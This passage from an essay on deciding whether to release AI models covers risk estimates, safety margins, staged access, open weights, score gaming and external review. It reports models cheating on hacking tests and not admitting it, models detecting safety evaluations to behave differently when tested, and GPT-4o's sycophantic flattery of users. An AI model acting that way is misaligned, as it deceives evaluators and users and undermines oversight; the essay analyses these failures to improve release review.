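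Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent in that period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk but made it more likely that similar gaps exist. It also retroactively raised its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

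A small chance of such a failure can outweigh everything else in a risk estimate. The invented company puts the yearly chance of contributing to a catastrophe under restricted release at 1 in a million, which assumes that its filters are on. Let *q* be the chance that they are off without anyone noticing, and suppose restricted release would then be as dangerous as full release. The chance of a catastrophe is

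$$(1-q)\times\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} + q\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}.$$

If *q* is 1%, the total is about 2 in a million, twice the original estimate. If *q* is 5%, it is about 6 in a million. More testing of the filters wouldn't reduce this added risk, but checking every week that they are running would. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg use the safety case for a particle accelerator to make the general point that when an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, most of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

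### Safety margins

Uncertainty alone isn't a reason to choose the most cautious option. If each additional harmful answer lowers the score by the same amount, an estimate of 120 harmful answers that is equally likely to be 50 too high or 50 too low gives the same average score as exactly 120. Uncertainty should count against an option when the likely errors mostly understate its harm. For example, filters can fail completely, but they can't work much better than a company assumes.

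Uncertainty should also count when an estimate is close to a hard limit. The EU's code for AI companies requires a safety margin between the risk a developer estimates and the risk it accepts. The developer chooses the size of the margin, but has to consider abilities the assessment may have missed, later improvements to the model, ways of evading safeguards, and how accurate similar assessments have been.

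If the company keeps its limit of a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe and wants a tenfold margin, it accepts only estimates of 1 in a million or less. Restricted release barely passes if the filters are certain to work, but fails if there is a 5% chance they are off. The company would then have to fix that weakness or hold the model back. If its estimate already includes the chance of failed filters, it shouldn't also widen the margin for them, because the margin is for errors it hasn't been able to estimate.

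Developers can also set a capability threshold well below the dangerous level, so that a model can cross it while the risk is still low. Anthropic treats a doubling in the pace of AI progress as an early warning of a much larger acceleration, at least a thousandfold jump in effective scale within a year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

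A margin helps only if the developer can tell when a model has used it up. Axios reported that Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased internal model, because the company's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

### When a delay for testing pays

More testing is worth doing only if the result could change the decision. Economists calculate the value of information by comparing the average outcome of deciding now with the average outcome of deciding after learning the truth.

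Suppose the true rate of harmful answers under full release is equally likely to be 60 or 180 per million conversations, so the average is still 120. As before, the managers treat one harmful answer as cancelling out 1,250 completed tasks, and a point of over-refusal as cancelling out half a point of task success.

| Harmful answers per million under full release | Net benefit of full over restricted release, per year |
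|---|---|
| 60 | 3.75 million tasks |
| 180 | −11.25 million tasks |
| Average | −3.75 million tasks |

Without further testing, the company should choose restricted release. A perfect test would have a 50% chance of leading it to switch to full release, which would gain 3.75 million tasks over a year of use. Otherwise, the company would stay with restricted release and gain nothing from the test. The expected value of the test is therefore half of 3.75 million, or about 1.9 million tasks.

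If the company holds the new model back during the test, it gives up the net benefit of restricted release, which is 9.25 million tasks a year. A delay of about ten weeks would cancel out the value of the test, so the test is worth running if it takes two months but not if it takes three.

Real tests are sometimes wrong. If this one is wrong 20% of the time, a good result still leaves a 20% chance that the true rate is 180. The test is then worth about 375,000 tasks, which justifies a delay of only about two weeks. If it is wrong 25% of the time, it is worth nothing, because even a good result wouldn't make full release better on average.

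The company can avoid most of the loss from waiting by making a restricted release while it tests. The test is then worth running if the extra tasks it is expected to gain are worth more than the test costs. These figures leave out the chance of a catastrophe, and a few more weeks of testing would reveal little about that chance. A delay could still be worthwhile because of that risk if engineers used the time to build better safeguards.

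### Approval in stages

Drug regulators often approve a drug before the evidence is complete and require the company to finish the studies afterwards. Under the FDA's accelerated approval programme, which began in 1992, a company can get approval by showing an effect on a substitute measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. It must then run further trials to confirm that patients live longer or feel better. The EU's conditional approvals, introduced in 2006, last one year, and companies must apply to renew them.

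Companies often finish the confirming trials late. The US health department's inspector general reported in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022) that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had incomplete trials. Of those 104, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date.

Many of the drugs also lack a proven benefit years after approval. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 uses of cancer drugs for more than five years. Only 20 had shown longer survival or better quality of life in the confirming trials. The FDA had nevertheless given regular approval to 29. Companies had withdrawn 10, and 7 were awaiting a decision.

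Withdrawing a drug can take years even after it fails a trial. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature births. A larger trial showed in 2019 that it didn't work, but the manufacturer resisted withdrawal and the approval lasted until April 2023. A company that already sells a drug has little reason to hurry a trial that might end its sales. Since the end of 2022, the FDA can require the confirming trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

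Staged access to an AI model, as with Claude Mythos Preview, can give a developer a reason to finish a study quickly. The developer loses customers with every month of delay if it must complete the study before moving from restricted to full release. A developer that makes a full release first and promises the study later has the same reason to be slow as Makena's manufacturer. The invented company could therefore write down in advance which results would justify wider access, and let restricted access lapse after a year unless managers renew it.

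A restricted stage also has to produce evidence. The way vetted businesses use the model won't show how criminals would use it, so the company learns less about misuse than about task success. It learns nothing from conversations it doesn't record, and the setting that switched off Anthropic's filters also stopped the system from recording the conversations those filters would have flagged.

Developers can also deploy a model in stages inside the company. Anthropic first used Model 2 in places with better controls. Its review before that step was much shorter than a normal release review and relied mostly on evidence from earlier versions of the model. thezvi welcomes the limited start but suggests the main review should perhaps come before widespread internal use, since the danger may be greatest there.

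When something goes wrong, a developer can cut off access to a model that runs on its own computers. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic took 90 minutes to shut out contractors who had obtained a key to Mythos Preview and other models. But they had already had access for several weeks, so stopping misuse quickly depends on noticing it.

### Models that nobody can recall

Some developers let people download a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training (not the weights in a score). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes such a release as irreversible. A developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but can't take back weights that people have already downloaded. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of large models.

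In the example from the testing calculation, suppose the company makes a full release through its own service and learns the true rate of harmful answers after a month. If the rate is 60, it continues and gains 3.75 million tasks over the year compared with restricted release. If the rate is 180, it loses about 0.9 million tasks in that month and then restricts access. On average it gains about 1.4 million tasks, so trying full release is better than staying with restricted release. This remains true as long as the company learns the rate within four months.

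If the company publishes the weights instead, it can't restrict access after bad news. The average result is then the original loss of 3.75 million tasks a year, which can continue for as long as people use the model. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a similar argument about developing wild land. When better information is coming, an irreversible choice needs a stronger case than a reversible one with the same average result.

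Even a reversible release needs a separate limit on catastrophic risk, because closing a service after an attack doesn't undo the deaths. A developer that publishes the weights also loses much of its ability to prevent the next attack. Users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and pass the altered copy on. The developer can't see who is misusing it, and a repaired version helps only if people choose to install it. Retraining on ordinary, harmless data sometimes weakens the safeguards by accident too.

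Tse and colleagues therefore argue that tests of dangerous abilities should trigger action at a lower level for models with published weights. In the invented company's table, such a model would need its own column, with harm estimated as if the filters didn't exist.

They also give reasons not to refuse every such release. The largest models need expensive computers and expertise to run and retrain, so the added risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Outside researchers can examine published weights in ways that online access doesn't allow, and defenders can adapt the model to their own systems. A hospital that can't send patient records outside its own network could use a downloaded model, but might get no benefit from one available only online.

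## Checking a score and keeping it from being gamed

Once a release depends on a score, people who want the release have a reason to raise the score, and the easiest way to raise it may not make the model any more helpful or less harmful. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The usual version is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

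In the invented company, full release scores 0.58 and restricted release scores 0.655. A team that wants full release can close the gap by cutting the measured rate of harmful answers from 120 per million conversations to 90. It could do this by improving the filters or by training the model on requests that resemble the test, but that training might lower the measured rate to 90 while customers still got 120. The team would also tend to neglect work on anything without a row in the table, because such work can't delay a launch.

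The managers could get the same result without changing the model, by lowering the swing for harmful answers from 100 points to less than 57. If they have seen the scores and a rival is about to launch, they may sincerely come to feel that 100 points was too many.

A company can also reword a threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, according to The Next Web. Anthropic says its models may significantly help relevant attackers but don't meet the new threshold. The change doesn't prove a bad motive, and thezvi finds the new wording reasonable as a main scenario, though too narrow as the only one. thezvi accepts that good evidence can justify loosening a rule, but wants much stronger justification when a pending event prompts the change.

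### High scores without the skill

Tests also become less useful over time. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems that developers widely used to compare models, and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined the problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the test. At least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole test, had faulty checks that rejected correct programs. Problems and solutions had also leaked into training data, so a model could pass some problems by remembering the answers.

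OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro. The pass rate of leading models on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited that test too.

Models can also inflate their scores by cheating, for example by looking up a published solution. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 leading models attempted 23 hacking tasks. They passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest instructions against cheating cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to.

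The UK's AI Security Institute got a similar result in July with five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. All five cheated on hacking tasks, and most didn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). The institute's staff read the runs before publishing results so that cheating doesn't inflate them.

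Cheating on a test can raise or lower a model's deployment score. A model that cheats on a test of useful work looks more helpful than it is, while one that cheats on a test of hacking ability looks more dangerous, and its developer may restrict it for no good reason. Harm scores can also come out too low. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports Neo Research's finding that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when someone is evaluating them. Such a model might refuse a request in a test and answer it in real use.

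A row for cheating would be of limited help. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 text games with planted loopholes and found that a model's cheating rate in one setting didn't predict its rate in another. A developer can do more by trying to cheat on a test before adopting it. Cheung (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, describes an automated tool that does this and got near-perfect scores on most of the tests it audited without solving any tasks. An extended version also repairs the flaws it finds. On four of the tests, it cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly all to under 10%.

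### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. Results mostly looked good on the company's standard tests, which cover skills such as maths and coding as well as personality and general usefulness. OpenAI had also given the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it.

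The warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before launch. Some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its release process didn't include a test for sycophancy. It had to weigh favourable measurements against the testers' vague unease. It launched the update because the users who tried it had liked it, a decision it now describes as "the wrong call".

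The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial but did harm together. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

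A larger trial with the same ratings probably wouldn't have caught the sycophancy. People often like being agreed with, so the harm raised the measured benefit. A weighted score built from the same measurements would also have favoured release, because they didn't include sycophancy or the testers' unease.

OpenAI could have taken another week to find out what felt wrong to the testers, without abandoning the update. The delay would have done little harm, since users already had a working version. But if any unease could block a launch indefinitely, a company would lose many good updates. This is easy to forget when siding with the testers in hindsight, because nobody hears about the updates that felt slightly off and turned out fine.

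OpenAI has since decided that problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality can block a launch, as other safety problems do. It can block a launch based on testers' judgment even if users' ratings are good, although it still decides which warnings are serious. The company also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations.

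### METR's review of a survey

An AI developer profits from a release and also judges whether its own case for the release is good enough. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi points out that Anthropic wants developers to make "a strong argument" for safety but presumably decides whether its own argument is strong. Readers who trust Anthropic to do this may not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI. thezvi also concedes that a government with a veto over releases could abuse it.

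METR externally reviewed one such argument. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research as very low, and used this rating, among others, in its risk-benefit determination. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the rating.

The evidence was thin because most of the tests had become too easy for the model. A score below 0.6 on one internal set of research tasks would have led Anthropic to rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher, but the model scored 0.613. Anthropic disclosed this and relied mainly on surveying 16 technical staff about whether the model, with better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the report, none of them thought it met the threshold.

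The lowest answer on the form was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45%. Five of the 16 had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question, and METR found that Anthropic had counted this as a no.

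METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five staff members it questioned after the survey, though METR received only summaries of the conversations. A larger problem is that the follow-up could change the result in only one direction, because Anthropic didn't question the other 11, some of whom might have decided that they had underestimated the model. Staff could also see from the survey's title and wording that its purpose was to help rule the ability in or out, and one heading referred to skills "that we don't expect to see".

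METR also objected to Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate research. METR said that AI could still speed up progress enormously if it ran all the experiments while people chose the overall direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of use in which no one credibly reported Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field. A company deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet have that record of use.

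In response to METR's criticisms, Anthropic was expected to state that one participant had never directly answered and to specify that the survey asked about "modest" improvements to the tools. METR published a second version of its review that assumed these changes. The changes made the description of the survey more accurate but didn't make the survey better evidence, and METR's overall finding stayed the same. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option for chances below 1%. By August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", with less confidence than before, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

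Anthropic could have vetoed METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) but published no objection and requested no redactions. METR hopes to end such vetoes. An outside reviewer also depends on what the company chooses to show it. METR later acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on trust and that its methods wouldn't withstand a developer trying to game the review.

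For the August report, Anthropic tried a reviewer with much more access, Claude Mythos 5, which could search internal messages, documents and code. Anthropic asked it whether the draft left out or misrepresented anything. The Next Web reported that after 24 minutes the model produced a review that called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair, but said it would have needed more time to address two of them in detail. A review like this can find omissions that an outsider couldn't, but it isn't independent, because Anthropic trained the reviewer and could publish the report whatever the review found.

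### Checks on drug makers

Drug companies have the same conflict of interest, so regulators don't rely on a company's own account of its results. A company normally has to state a trial's main outcome, and how it will analyse the data, before it sees the results, so it can't measure twenty outcomes and present the best one as the main one.

Choosing the main outcome in advance may make a large difference. In a 2015 study of large, publicly funded American heart trials, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found that 17 of 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. Only 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, did so. Treatments and trial methods also changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Anthropic could have used the same safeguard in its survey by deciding how to treat unclear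 answers before collecting any responses.

The FDA also gets data on individual patients and reanalyses it. In 2010 one of its reviewers, Thomas Marciniak, examined patient records from a trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone and reported errors that favoured the drug. Researchers at Duke University later re-examined the trial and largely confirmed the original results, and in 2013 the FDA moved to lift most of its restrictions on the drug. Access to the records allowed other people to check both the company's results and Marciniak's criticism of them.

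For difficult decisions, the FDA can ask a committee of outside experts to question the company in public and vote. The vote isn't binding. In November 2020, ten of eleven advisers rejected the main evidence for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved it the following June, and three advisers resigned in protest. Because the vote was public, everyone could see that the agency had gone against the committee's advice.

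These checks come before a drug goes on sale, and the FDA can refuse approval. METR began its official review in March, when Opus 4.6 was already in public use, and had no power over the release.

### A procedure for a reviewer

A developer could give an internal or outside reviewer some of the same powers. The reviewer shouldn't gain from the release, and should see the test transcripts as well as the scores. They should be able to block a decision until the developer has fixed a problem. For the invented company, the reviewer would check the proposal for a restricted release.

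The reviewer first recomputes the scores with other ranges, adjusting the swing points to match. If the ranking changes, the company has made a mistake with its weights, and the decision should wait until someone corrects them.

The next check is to use other people's weights. Restricted release ranks first for anyone who would give up between about 700 and 10,500 completed tasks to avoid one harmful answer, a range that includes the managers' figure of 1,250. If possible victims would give up 10,000, they prefer restricted release to holding the model back only if it adds no more than 10.5 harmful answers per million conversations. The company estimates that it adds 10, but that estimate could be off by 20, which is enough to reverse their preference.

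The company should pause the decision if a plausible error would make a safer option score best under the weights of the people at risk. Here it would, so the company should measure the rate more precisely, improve the filters or explain publicly why it is giving those people's weights less influence. An error that would make full release score best is less urgent, because the company can widen access later.

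The reviewer then adds a model that refuses everything. It has no task success rate, because the company counts only attempted tasks, so the reviewer instead uses the share of all legitimate requests completed, scaled to the earlier range of 54% to 80%. The model completes none and scores about −0.54, far below the 0.48 for hold. But if the spreadsheet turns values below a range into zero, as some do, the model scores 0.5 and beats the one the company already sells. The company should then stop the decision, because either the formula is wrong or the company should ask why it keeps its current model in service.

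Removing one criterion at a time shows which evidence the choice depends on. The table keeps the other weights as they were.

| Criterion removed | Hold | Restricted release | Full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | **0.655** | 0.58 |
| Task success | **0.47** | 0.415 | 0.28 |
| Over-refusal | 0.40 | **0.615** | 0.50 |
| Harmful answers | 0.07 | 0.28 | **0.38** |

Without the task success row, the company would hold the model back, so the case for releasing it at all depends on that row. The evidence comes from a customer trial, and the reviewer should read some of the transcripts to check that the model did the tasks without cheating. Removing the harmful answers row would change the decision to a full release, so the reviewer should also check whether engineers trained the model on questions like those in the test. The company should stop the decision if it depends on a row that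 the reviewer can't verify.

The reviewer also checks whether a large enough benefit would make the score favor something the company says it would never do. With the earlier dollar figures, full release scores higher than restricted release once each of its extra tasks is worth more than $330, despite 99 more expected deaths a year. If the company wouldn't accept those deaths however large the benefit, it needs a hard limit and should postpone the decision until it has one.

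A harm with no row is even easier to offset, because it doesn't lower the score. The reviewer should therefore read the testers' notes, require a written answer to every serious warning, and stop the decision if any goes unanswered. This rule might have stopped the GPT-4o update.

Finally, the reviewer asks who set the weights, ranges and limits, and when. Ziosi and colleagues note that this early planning determines which impacts get the most attention and how much risk counts as acceptable. If the managers gave harmful answers 100 points in March, saw the scores in May and then cut the points to 50, full release would move into first place, by 0.64 to 0.62. When a late change alters the winner, the decision should wait until people who haven't seen the scores and don't gain from the release set the weights again. The managers may have had a good reason for the change, such as learning that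 most of the harmful answers were milder than they had assumed. They can give that evidence to the new group without saying which option it favours.
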